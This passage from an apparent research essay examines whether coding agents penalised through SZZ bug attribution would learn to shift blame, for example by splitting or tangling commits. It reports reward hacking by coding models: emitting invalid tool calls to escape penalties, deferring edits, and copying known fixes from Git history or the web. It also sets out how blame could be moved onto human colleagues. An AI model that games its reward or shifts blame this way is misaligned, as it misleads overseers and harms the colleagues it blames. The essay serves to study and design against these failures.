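The last kind includes the strict date check on Ben's patch. Rezk and colleagues traced 35% of these cases to the date filter, more than to any other cause. They concluded that the filter is too aggressive, because a follow-up fix often cites the same bug report as the first attempt.

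Splitting work into smaller commits can create ghosts. Suppose the pricing function had a line that converted percentages to fractions, and a programmer replaced it with a call to a new helper function. If the programmer does this in one commit, that commit adds a line that blame can later trace back to it. If the programmer deletes the old line in one commit and adds the call in the next, blame can never return the first commit, even if the deletion caused the bug.

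The deletion is still easy to find in the history, because Git can list every commit that changed a function, including those that only removed lines from it. A scoring tool could search that list when blame finds nothing. A commit that only deletes lines is not suspicious in itself. Rezk and colleagues read 307 such commits, and the most common purpose, at 39.7%, was to clean up unneeded code.

Some of the filters they describe would be dangerous in a penalty rule. Researchers often drop commits that change more than 100 files or 10,000 lines, on the grounds that these are mostly routine maintenance. Da Costa and colleagues also proposed dropping commits that SZZ blames for unusually many bugs, since one change is unlikely to have caused them all. In a reward rule, these filters, like a filter for tangled commits, would give full points to the commits they drop, which are the largest ones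 and those blamed for the most bugs.

### How commit size and order affect L-SZZ and R-SZZ

Suppose the agent writes 30 lines of code for a new kind of discount, and one of them is wrong. It can submit the code as one commit or as three commits of ten lines each. The fix rewrites the wrong line and also an unrelated line from an older 20-line commit of Ana's. SZZ therefore has two candidates, Ana's commit and the agent's commit that contains the mistake.

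| Rule | Agent submits one commit | Agent submits three commits |
|---|---|---|
| R-SZZ, which charges the latest candidate | Agent −1, Ana 1 | Agent 1 in total, Ana 1 |
| L-SZZ, which charges the largest candidate | Agent −1, Ana 1 | Agent 3 in total, Ana −1 |

Under R-SZZ, the agent is blamed either way, and its total rises only because the scoring rule counts each commit instead of each task. Under L-SZZ, the blame moves to Ana because her 20 lines outnumber the agent's ten. Scoring by task wouldn't correct that, since L-SZZ would still choose her commit. L-SZZ uses a commit's size as evidence of fault, but that size depends on how the author divides the work.

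R-SZZ depends on order in a similar way. If the agent submits all 30 lines on Friday, its commit is later than anything Ben did that week. If it submits the faulty ten lines on Monday, Ben edits a neighbouring line on Tuesday, and a fix later touches both lines, Ben's commit is the latest candidate. This can happen without anyone planning it, and is more likely when the agent commits its work in pieces over several days.

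Petrulio and colleagues saw both rules fail in practice. At Mozilla, they counted 547 bug-introducing commits that exactly one SZZ variant missed, and L-SZZ missed 377 of them. In a sample they read, L-SZZ had often chosen a large refactoring over the small commit that introduced the bug. R-SZZ had often chosen a refactoring made after that commit.

The history records the size and date of every commit, so anyone can check how much splitting the work into commits affected a score. One way is to combine an author's commits for the same task and run the attribution rule again. If the blame moves to somebody else, the result depended on the split, and a person or a test should decide the case.

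Small commits are usually good practice. They are easier to review and undo, and when a test starts to fail, searching through them narrows the cause to a smaller change. A rule that treated a long series of small commits as a sign of blame shifting would penalize agents for doing what most reviewers want.

### Squashing, copying and reverting

Maintainers also change the commit history when they squash a pull request, which can make SZZ more or less accurate. If Ben's patch P and the later repair F belong to the same pull request, squashing them produces a single commit that replaces the agent's faulty line with the right one, so blame correctly returns B. But if B is squashed with 40 other edits in a pull request, SZZ can only blame the combined commit, and its size makes L-SZZ more likely to pick it.

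Squashing can also hide who wrote what. Git records one author for each commit, so if Ana and the agent both contributed to a squashed pull request, the author field may name only one of them. Three of the six projects that Bludau and Pretschner studied mostly squash their pull requests. In Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, squashing hid the original commits of 4,823 of 8,036 pull requests. GitHub usually keeps those commits in its record of the pull request, where a scoring tool can look them up.

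Rebasing gives commits new identifiers, so a label that uses an old identifier points to a commit that isn't in the main history. Lyu and colleagues found 1,337 kernel fixes that referred to a missing commit, 1.7% of those with a "Fixes:" tag. Rebasing caused some of these bad references, and formatting mistakes or work on another branch caused others.

*Cherry-picking* means copying a commit's change to another branch as a new commit. A shop might keep a stable branch for its live website and copy B there. If programmers later repair both branches, SZZ blames B on one branch and the copy on the other, and the scoring rule penalizes the agent twice for one mistake. Git keeps the original author's name on the copy and records separately who made the copy, so the listed author is usually right. To avoid the double penalty, the scoring rule can compare the two diffs and count identical changes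 once.

Teams often revert a change that causes trouble and later put it back, which programmers call *re-landing*. Suppose B breaks the layout of a page. Ben reverts B, then re-lands it unchanged after somebody repairs the layout. Blame attributes the faulty return line to Ben because his commit was the last to add it, so the agent keeps its point for B.

This history is easier to trace than usual because Git's standard revert message includes the hash of the reverted commit. A tool can follow these messages from Ben's second commit back to B. Any differences between B and the version Ben re-landed are his, and the rest of the code is still the agent's.

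Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of SZZ Variants Through a Developer-informed Oracle* that filtering out reverts gives SZZ a small but real improvement. When SZZ is used to assign a penalty, the tool should also keep searching after it skips the revert, because otherwise it clears Ben without blaming the agent's commit.

### Grouping commits by pull request

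A more general remedy is to treat related commits as one unit, as PR-SZZ does with pull requests. It compares the fixing commit with the last version before the fixing pull request, rather than with the commit's parent.

PR-SZZ solves Ben's problem if P and F belong to the same pull request. It compares F with the code as it stood before P, finds that the return line has changed, and traces the old line to B. In the six projects they studied, Bludau and Pretschner found 205 commits that B-SZZ had blamed even though they were part of the pull request that fixed the bug. Those commits can't have introduced the bug that the pull request was meant to fix.

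PR-SZZ also ignores candidates that are newer than the fixing pull request. It selects one of the remaining commits, preferring one whose own pull request has a link to the fixing pull request. A penalty rule would need to treat these links carefully, because anyone who can comment on a pull request can add one. Each link's author is visible, so the rule could ignore links added by the agent it is scoring.

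To test the method, one of the two authors traced 300 fixes by hand, 50 from each project. The sample excluded fixes on which all the SZZ variants agreed, so these cases were harder than average.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| L-SZZ | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| R-SZZ | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| PR-SZZ, all candidates | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| PR-SZZ, one selected | 0.50 | 0.39 |

With one selected commit, PR-SZZ has clearly better precision than the older rules, but half of the commits it blames did not introduce the bug, and it misses about six in ten of the commits that did. Its F1 is 0.44, the same as B-SZZ's.

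PR-SZZ doesn't help if Ben's patch and the final repair are in separate pull requests, which is likely when a week passes between them. It doesn't help with the changed checkout form either, because the links only affect the choice among commits the search has already found, and the search never reaches the form.

### Grouping commits by work item

WIA-SZZ uses the functions that commits change to try to identify *work items*, which are groups of commits that contribute to the same feature or repair. It doesn't need pull requests. Perez-Rosero and colleagues reason that the commit that introduces a bug and the commit that fixes it usually belong to the same work item. In 667 of the 818 cases they studied (82%), the two commits changed at least one function in common.

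WIA-SZZ first lists the functions that the fix changed. It then searches back from the fix to 30 days before the bug report and counts how many of those functions each commit changed. A commit joins the group, called a work item, if it changed at least 70% of them. If the fix changed three functions, a commit that changed only two of them is left out, because 70% of three is 2.1. WIA-SZZ then picks one commit from the group as the one that introduced the bug. If it finds no suitable commit, it falls back on an ordinary SZZ variant.

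Perez-Rosero and colleagues checked a sample of work items by hand and judged the grouping 64% accurate. They then ran WIA-SZZ on the oracle that Rosa and colleagues built in 2021 from GitHub commits, and it found a work item for 54% of the fixes. Its F1 score was 2% to 9% higher than those of six older variants overall, and 3% to 14% higher on the fixes with a work item.

Those gains are modest, and some may come from the test conditions. The method needs a bug report date, but few fixes in that oracle have one, so most of the dates were probably simulated. Perez-Rosero and colleagues found that their method works much better with the date filter than without it. A simulated date can make that filter look more useful than it is, as the GitHub results for R-SZZ showed.

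In the story with Ben's patch, F changes only the pricing function. Commits A, B, C and P all changed that function, so each reaches the threshold if it is recent enough. Ben's harmless currency line in C counts as much as the agent's faulty formula in B. The group at least includes B, which blame would miss because P was the last commit to change the line. In the story with the changed checkout form, the agent's commit isn't in the group, because it didn't change the pricing function.

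### What larger units cost

A larger unit of blame is more likely to include the commit that introduced the bug, but it also contains more code that didn't cause it. Petrulio and colleagues measured this at Mozilla, where the commits for one task form a *commit-set*. They ran SZZ on every commit in the fixing set and blamed every set that contained a commit SZZ returned.

| Mozilla data | B-SZZ precision / recall | R-SZZ precision / recall |
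|---|---|---|
| All 5,348 bugs | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| 1,586 bugs where the cause and the fix were single commits | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.39 |

B-SZZ's precision was three times as high when the bug was introduced in one commit and fixed in one commit, with almost the same recall. This may be partly because bugs with a one-commit fix are simpler. But each extra commit in a fix also gives SZZ more unrelated lines to trace, as a tangled fix does.

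The unit that receives the penalty also grows. In the 300 cases Bludau and Pretschner checked, 275 of the bug-inducing commits were only partly to blame. These commits changed 102 files on average, and only a small fraction of those files were related to the bug. An agent that scores −1 for such a commit learns that something in it was wrong, but not which part.

Petrulio and colleagues also trained a model to predict which commits in a fixing set would lead SZZ to the right cause, and then ran SZZ only on those. On 145 bugs from other projects, this raised B-SZZ's precision from 0.09 to 0.44 but lowered its recall from 0.51 to 0.34. The most useful predictor was a commit's share of the deleted lines in the set, which again depends on how whoever writes the fix splits it into commits. For 58 of the 145 bugs, the model used with B-SZZ rejected every commit in the fixing set, so a reward system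 based on this method would penalize no one for those bugs.

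## Would an agent penalised through SZZ learn to shift blame?

An agent can reduce its SZZ penalties by causing fewer bugs, or by having fewer of its bugs traced back to it.

### The size of the incentive

Suppose the shop charges every candidate in full, so that any commit SZZ names scores −1 instead of 1, a penalty of 2. Call *p* the chance that a commit contains a bug that somebody later fixes, and *q* the chance that SZZ then names that commit. On average, a commit's own bugs cost its author:

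expected penalty = 2 × *p* × *q*

If *q* is 0.69, which was B-SZZ's recall on the GitHub fixes, and *p* is 0.10, a round number chosen for illustration, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.10 × 0.69 = 0.138 points per commit.

| What changes | *p* | *q* | Expected penalty | Fixed bugs per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.138 | 10 |
| The agent causes half as many bugs | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 5 |
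| SZZ names the guilty commit half as often | 0.10 | 0.345 | 0.069 | 10 |

Both changes save 0.069 points, but only the first prevents any bugs. The second may also take less effort. To halve *p*, an agent has to run more tests or read more of the surrounding code, while *q* can depend on something as easy to change as where one commit ends and the next begins.

*p* can also fall without the code improving, because it includes only bugs that somebody fixes. If the shop stops counting after 30 days, a bug that surfaces on day 31 brings no penalty. This is a gap in the same rule, but it isn't blame shifting, since nobody else takes the penalty.

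The agent would also be penalised for bugs it didn't cause. In 100 commits containing ten bugs, B-SZZ would blame about 7 commits correctly and 11 wrongly at its precision of 0.39 on the GitHub fixes, assuming it never blamed the same innocent commit twice. The agent would lose 0.216 points per commit to wrong blame, more than the 0.138 it would lose for real bugs. It could therefore avoid more of the penalty by keeping its changes out of fixes for other people's bugs, for example by leaving old code alone, than by writing perfect code.

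### Random errors and learnable errors

Even if SZZ often blames the wrong commit, the penalty would teach an agent to shift blame only if those errors depend on what the agent does.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in a reward. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on something else in the task or the answer, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. If SZZ missed 31% of bug-introducing commits at random, an agent could do nothing to make a miss more likely. But SZZ misses them more often when, for example, a fix contains unrelated edits or somebody has since renamed a variable on the faulty line.

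In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how random reward errors affect a common training method, which samples several answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The result depends on *J*, the share of good answers that earn the reward minus the share of bad answers that do. In their analysis, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If *J* is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect reward. If *J* is zero, the model makes no progress, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They found the same boundary at zero when they randomly flipped rewards while training a small model to write Python.

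In the shop, about 88% of innocent commits and 31% of guilty ones would keep their point, which gives a *J* of 0.57. If SZZ's errors were random, the penalty should still push the agent towards fewer bugs. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final result if training has a fixed budget.

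Systematic errors can be much worse. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately put faults in the program that marked the answers. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the models switched to another format. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did lasting damage. With "Certainly" as the word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with correct marking. With "python", it fell to 0.6%, because the model produced Python-like code and then gave an arbitrary number as the result, rather than simply adding the word to a normal answer.

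The damage depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much extra reward the word earned. Agents already refactor code and divide up their work for ordinary reasons, so habits that could shift blame seem common enough before training. The small reward is a bigger obstacle, because a habit that halves *q* gains only 0.069 points per commit, while an accepted word turned a wrong answer into a fully rewarded one. When Egashira and colleagues made the marking program accept a word only half of the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

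An agent could learn to shift blame without knowing what SZZ is. Suppose it sometimes submits a task as one commit and sometimes as three, and the team uses L-SZZ, which blames the largest candidate commit. The sessions with three small commits will score slightly higher on average, so training will make them more common, even though no person or agent planned to blame Ana.

An agent could learn to shift blame even if doing so earns no more than honest work. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, training converges on whichever was most common at the start. Halving *p* and halving *q* earn the same reward, so an agent that already splits its work more often than it writes extra tests could drift towards splitting.

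### Individual and pooled scores

When blame moves from the agent's commit B to Ben's commit C, Ben loses 2 points and the agent gains 2. If the agent's reward covers only its own commits, Ben's loss has no effect on what the agent learns.

The same is true if "Ben" is another copy of the same model, because this kind of training attaches each score only to the session that received it. The session that moved the blame gets a good score, so training reinforces what happened in it. Training also discourages writing harmless currency lines, because the session that wrote one gets −1.

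Attaching scores this way also makes one method of shifting blame harder to learn. If the agent repairs its own bug in a later session and tangles the fix with other edits, the tangling raises the score of the faulty commit, B. The fixing commit, F, earns its point for being merged either way. Training therefore reinforces the tangling only if the repair session's score includes what happens to B, as it would if the shop scored a month of the agent's work as a whole. Training can reinforce a habit in B itself, such as how large the agent makes the commit, without meeting that condition.

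*Pooled scoring* gives everyone in a group the same score, usually the average. With equally split blame, A, B and C average 1/3 whether the fix is clean or tangled, so the group gains nothing from tangling it. If every candidate instead receives the full blame, the tangled fix lowers the average from 1/3 to −1, and the group has a reason to keep its fixes clean.

This works only if the pool includes everyone who could be blamed. If the pool contains only agents, an agent still gains by shifting a penalty to Ana or by leaving SZZ with no candidate.

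Pooling also gives each agent less reason to be careful. In an average over ten agents, a bug lowers the score of the agent that wrote it by 0.2 points instead of 2. Giving every agent the total would restore the full 2 points, but each agent's score would also depend on the bugs of nine others. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of language models to answer questions together, uses the team's best result because a total would favour larger teams just for their size. That wouldn't suit blame, since one good commit would give the team a good score even if the other nine were faulty.

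According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), most research on training several agents together treats a team reward as a weak signal for each agent. But it also cites StarCraft tests in which agents trained only on the team reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate methods. The games in those tests end quickly with a clear result, so pooled bug reports would probably be harder to learn from.

There is some evidence that agents take less responsibility in teams even without training. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared teams of language-model agents with the same model working alone, and found that diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the difference in how safely they behaved. A third option, between individual and pooled scoring, is to compare the team's result with what it would have been without one agent's contribution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several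 training methods of this kind. For the pricing bug, this would mean determining whether customers would still have been charged the wrong price if B had never existed, which SZZ isn't designed to do.

### Two cases from a coding model in use

The closest evidence from a working product comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions to the model into rewards. In about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, updates the model, runs it through a set of tests and can release the new version.

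To read a file or run a command, Composer must produce a *tool call* in the right format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do when a request is unclear, so the problem was harder to spot than a broken tool call. But the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, and Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed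 the change in behaviour through monitoring and altered the reward.

Both cases have close parallels in a penalty based on SZZ. Discarding broken calls is the same mistake as giving full points to a tangled or oversized commit because a filter removes it from the analysis. You would also expect an agent to put off risky edits if it can be blamed for any old line it touches. Together, the cases show that a coding model in commercial use can learn to avoid a penalty in ways its designers didn't intend, and that the designers may notice only because they measure something other than the reward.

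No other author took the penalty in either case, though. Composer removed a failure from the record by making broken calls, and avoided the risk of one by asking questions. The feedback also came much faster than a bug report would, because users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often either behaviour occurred, or how many updates it took to appear.

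### Agents that search the history for answers

Several studies from 2026 report that models used version history for *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Many coding tests use real bugs that programmers fixed years ago. If the agent's copy of the project still contains the later commits, or the agent can reach the internet, it can find the original fix and copy it.

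*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, describes an automated audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. It usually found the fix on the web, and in 9% of attempts it searched the project's Git history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

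*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examines the same problem during training. The team had already removed the later commits from the training projects, but the model still searched the history for an answer in 21.11% of its attempts. Searching did not help, as those attempts succeeded 56.55% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. Retrieving the solution from elsewhere was rarer (4.32% of attempts) but worked 72.34% of the time. The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the agent reached each answer. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

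In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave a range of models 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as Linux, in an environment that didn't contain the answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it because it compares finished models rather than the same model before and after such training.

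A habit like this can also spread without further training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models that learned to cheat on automated tests, then showed their code to other models as examples. Some of the other models almost never copied the cheating, but one did so in about 85% of its submissions. Code review let fewer cheating submissions through, but reviewing agents sometimes rejected honest work too. Agents routinely imitate the code and commits already in a project, so an odd way of dividing up work could plausibly spread the same way.

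These studies are strong evidence that agents can use version history to their advantage. But every agent in them that used the history read it to find an answer, which helped within the same session. Shifting blame means writing history in a way that benefits the agent only after somebody finds a bug. The Qwen result also suggests that a habit can persist for a while without being rewarded, so an unusual commit pattern in an agent's work wouldn't prove that a penalty had caused it.

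### How much of the history an agent writes

An agent's influence over SZZ depends on who edits its code afterwards and, above all, on who fixes it.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests by five coding agents. Of those with a full 30 days of follow-up, 4.5% needed a fix that the researchers could verify. The same agent wrote 69.6% of these fixes. The share was 95% for GitHub Copilot, 72.7% for Devin and 59.2% for OpenAI's Codex. "The same agent" means the same product, which may have been working for a different person and without memory of the original task. The researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their data set, so they would have missed a repair that a person committed directly.

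Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 projects over 13 months. Bug fixes changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines within 180 days. Nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines came from agents' commits. That figure counts lines, so a few large fixes affect it heavily, and it includes fixes by any agent, not just the one that wrote the line.

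Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, looked at edits of all kinds and found a different pattern. Humans had made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that changed agents' code after it was merged. When an agent did make the change, it was almost always the same agent that had written the code.

These results probably differ because they count different things. Agents seem to do much of the work of fixing their own bugs but only a small part of all later editing. If so, an agent has more influence over which lines a fix replaces than over who last touched them. Tangled fixes would then offer more opportunity to shift blame than later refactoring. However, they are also the route that ordinary training is least likely to reinforce, because the gain goes to an earlier session's commit.

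All of these projects are open source, and most of the data come from 2025, when agents did less of the work. In a company where agents write nearly all the code, they would control both the fix and the edits in between. With few humans left to blame, the penalty would also mostly move from one agent to another.

### Why the record so far can't settle it

Checking whether an agent's record improves after a penalty starts could be an unreliable way to detect blame shifting, as a study by Rahman and colleagues shows. They measured how soon somebody changed the lines that agents and humans had written, and did not use SZZ. Their data covered 854,139 lines from 215 projects, and they repeated the analysis under 88 combinations of reasonable choices.

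Whether Devin's code looked worse than human code depended on how the data were analysed. In comparisons across projects, it looked worse, meaning that somebody changed it sooner, in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. But lines in one project are not independent, since a single commit can change thousands of them. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared Devin only with humans in the same project, none did. Only 31 projects contained both, so that comparison could have missed any difference smaller than threefold, and it doesn't show that Devin's code is as good as human code.

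The way commits are labelled as bug fixes can also change the result. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, agents' code received bug fixes at 0.68 times the human rate with labels based mainly on keywords, and at 1.37 times with labels from language models. Neither result was statistically significant. The choice of outcome can also change the ranking. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that follow-up commits were about as frequent for Devin's code as for human code, relative to the size of the change, but that maintainers reverted Devin's pull requests about 1.3 times as often.

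A company that compared its agent's SZZ score before and after introducing a penalty would face all of these problems. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether *p* or *q* had fallen, because the score is their product.

### Reasons to doubt that an agent would learn it

An SZZ penalty would usually arrive when the model version that wrote the faulty commit was long out of date. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the fixes that came within 30 days came in the first week. A week is quick for a bug report, but it spans more than thirty of Cursor's five-hour training cycles. Jackson and colleagues want each update to use data from the current version of the model, because older data make training harder.

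The gain is also hard to detect among all the other blame. With the numbers from the start of this section, about 18% of commits would score −1, and halving *q* would reduce that to about 14%. You would need about 900 commits of each kind before that difference was twice its standard error. If only 4.5% of commits led to a fix, you would need about 2,200. A large company might be able to collect that many, but tasks in real projects also vary in difficulty, which adds more noise.

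SZZ would also be hard to use with training methods that compare several answers to the same task. A model can write eight versions of a change, but the maintainer merges only one. The other seven have no later history, so SZZ cannot assess them.

Models also leave some faults in a reward unexploited. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained a model on programming tests known to accept some wrong answers. They report that the leaky tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the model's accuracy on other tasks barely changed, and the share of wrong answers that slipped through didn't grow over 800 training steps. Unlike the words in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, these faults weren't chosen to be easy to trigger. SZZ's errors also arise by accident from how its rule works, and the agent only partly controls them.

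All of these difficulties make it just as hard for an agent to learn to write fewer bugs, since that saves the same number of points as shifting blame. The agent could still learn one faster if it is easier to discover by chance. But if the penalty is too late and too noisy to teach an agent to shift blame, it may also be too weak to be worth having.

Two kinds of training would remove most of these obstacles. The first uses simulation, where a program can play out months of commits and bug reports in minutes, separately for each version of a change. The second replaces the delayed penalty with a prediction. A model trained on SZZ's labels could score a commit immediately, and *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) is an attempt to train such a model even though some of the labels are wrong. An agent trained on that score would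 learn to write commits that the model scores as safe, which again may or may not have fewer bugs.

### An experiment that could decide it

There appears to be no published case of a coding agent trained on SZZ labels, and no direct demonstration of one learning to shift blame. The reasons to expect it are that an agent penalised through SZZ would have an incentive to shift blame, and that models have exploited other faulty rewards.

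An experiment in simulated projects could test this directly. The agent would work through a long series of tasks alongside scripted colleagues who also edit the code. Some tasks would contain ordinary details that are easy to get wrong, such as a discount that arrives as a percentage. The agent would fix some of the resulting bugs, and the colleagues would fix the rest. Researchers would run hidden tests on every commit to find when each failure began, so they would know the true cause regardless of what SZZ returned.

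They would train copies of the same model under five different rewards:

| Reward | What costs the agent points | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Merge only | Nothing after merging | Shows how the agent works without a penalty |
| True cause | The hidden tests trace a bug to its commit | Shows what an accurate penalty teaches |
| Random error | As above, but with random misses and false blame at SZZ's usual rates | Shows the effect of noise alone |
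| SZZ, individual | SZZ names its commit | Tests the incentive to shift blame |
| SZZ, pooled | SZZ names anybody's commit, and all authors share the average | Tests whether pooling removes the incentive |

The important step is to measure *p*, the share of the agent's commits that the hidden tests identify as the cause of a bug that was later fixed, separately from *q*, the share of those bug-causing commits that SZZ blames. If the individual SZZ penalty works as intended, *p* falls and *q* stays about the same. If the agent learns to shift blame, *q* falls under that penalty but not under the true-cause or random-error rewards, and SZZ wrongly blames other authors' commits more often.

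*q* could also fall without any blame-shifting, if the agent stopped making the kinds of bug that SZZ traces easily but kept making those it can't trace. To check, the researchers could take the trained agent's finished work, regroup the changes into one commit per task, separate unrelated edits from the fixes, and run SZZ again. If the blame returned to the agent, the way it had arranged its commits had shifted the blame. They could also train one group of agents with L-SZZ and another with R-SZZ. Habits that help an agent only under the rule it trained on would be strong evidence that it learned them from that rule.

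Detecting a fall in *q* from 0.69 to 0.59 would take about 360 fixed bugs per reward, or 3,600 commits if one in ten leads to a fix. That assumes a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run several times, because chance can decide whether a model discovers a fault. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed after the model found a way to fool the judge.

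The first version should penalise the agent immediately and give it plenty of control over fixes. Later versions could delay the penalty and have colleagues make more of the fixes, until the setting resembled a real project. If the agent shifted blame only in the first version, that would show that blame shifting was possible, but not that it was likely in practice. If the agent didn't shift blame even there, after enough training for the true-cause penalty to reduce bugs, there would be much less reason to worry about blame shifting in a live project, where it would be harder to learn.

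## Which attribution methods and reward rules are harder to mislead?

An agent can shift blame only through evidence it controls. Newer attribution methods use different evidence than SZZ does, and a designer can change the reward so that the agent gains less from a wrong attribution.

### How language-model agents search a history

The most accurate recent methods use a language-model agent that runs commands, reads the results and decides where to search next. Risse and Böhme built two of these methods.

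SZZ-Agent starts by showing the model the commits that git blame returns and asking whether one of them caused the bug. If the model rejects them all, or git blame returns nothing, SZZ-Agent lists every commit that changed the files in the fix. It picks a version from the middle of the list, and the model reads the code, without running it, to decide whether the bug is already there. The search then continues in the half that must contain the commit that introduced the bug.

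Risse and Böhme then found that the agent did at least as well without this halving. Simple-SZZ-Agent puts all the commits in a folder and asks the agent to pick one. Its F1 on 200 kernel fixes was 0.81. The best earlier method, LLM4SZZ, which uses a language model to assess the commits that blame returns, scored 0.64. SZZ-Agent also scored 0.81 on 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended, so its score wasn't just due to memorized answers.

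The folder can hold more than a thousand commits, so the agent searches it for a short piece of text from the fix, typically about 20 characters long, instead of reading every commit. For the pricing bug it might search for `price * discount`, which appears in B. One kernel fix only added a check, so blame had nothing to trace. The agent searched for a function name from the fix's message and found the commit that had introduced the function.

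Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code even more freedom. They provided the fix and a read-only copy of the whole repository, and asked it to find the cause without telling it how to search. It achieved an F1 of 0.771 on 79 Java fixes, compared with 0.50 for R-SZZ, the best of the old rules. Only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands were `git blame`. In most runs it listed the history, often just the first line of each commit message, and then opened the commits that looked relevant.

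With corrected labels, Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.938 on 67 fixes. That figure somewhat overstates its performance, because the four labels Kondo and colleagues corrected and the 12 cases they dropped all came from cases where Claude Code had disagreed with the developer at least once. But the correction also raised the scores of other methods, including Simple-SZZ-Agent, whose F1 rose from 0.696 to 0.826.

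Two cheaper systems look beyond blame without giving the agent an unrestricted search. *AgentSZZ* gives a small model five search tools and tells it to start with blame, then look further if blame doesn't find the commit that introduced the bug. *AgenticSZZ* builds a map of commits linked by the files and functions they changed, and an agent explores the map.

| Method | F1, Linux kernel | F1, GitHub Java | Model cost per fix |
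|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.51 | 0.40 | none |
| AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.74 | $0.009 |
| AgenticSZZ | 0.68 | 0.79 | $0.004 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.81 | 0.75 | $0.38 |
| Claude Code, whole repository | not tested | 0.77 | $0.17 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models and samples, and Kondo and colleagues removed more clues from the fix messages. In earlier tests, researchers had deleted the hash of the bug-introducing commit, but 32 of the 79 messages still contained other clues, such as a description of the feature that commit had added or an apology for introducing the bug. On the cleaned messages, with the same model as Claude Code, AgentSZZ scored 0.685 and Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.696.

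All four are a big improvement on B-SZZ, but a penalty based on them would still fall on some authors who didn't introduce the bug. At Claude Code's precision of 0.77, about 23 of every 100 commits it blamed would be wrong, going by the original labels. Ignoring AgentSZZ's low-confidence answers would probably leave most of its errors in place, because it had marked 40 of a sample of 50 wrong answers as high confidence.

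### What these methods trust instead

The agents rely mostly on text that people wrote, including commit messages, names in the code and the text of the fix, whereas blame relies on which commit last changed a line. In Simple-SZZ-Agent's logs, 48% of the search terms came from lines the fix had removed and 44% from the fix's commit message.

Reading commit messages helps some attribution methods find causes that blame can't reach. *LLMBisect* (2025), which uses a language model, describes a kernel fix that added a check to one function while its message mentioned another. The system looks up the functions a message mentions, which in this case led it towards the commit that introduced the bug. Cao and colleagues' system reads the public description of a security bug, then the message of each commit it reaches as it traces back through the history. But if messages count as evidence, whoever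 writes them has some influence over which commit is blamed.

Risse and Böhme measured how much SZZ-Agent depends on the fix by withholding parts of it. They used the 100 recent kernel fixes, on which the original SZZ algorithm scored 0.56.

| What SZZ-Agent received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.81 |
| Message only | 0.77 |
| Diff only | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.48 |

The commit message or the diff alone is nearly enough for the attribution agent, so a vague message does little harm if the diff is clear. With neither, the agent does worse than the original 2005 SZZ algorithm.

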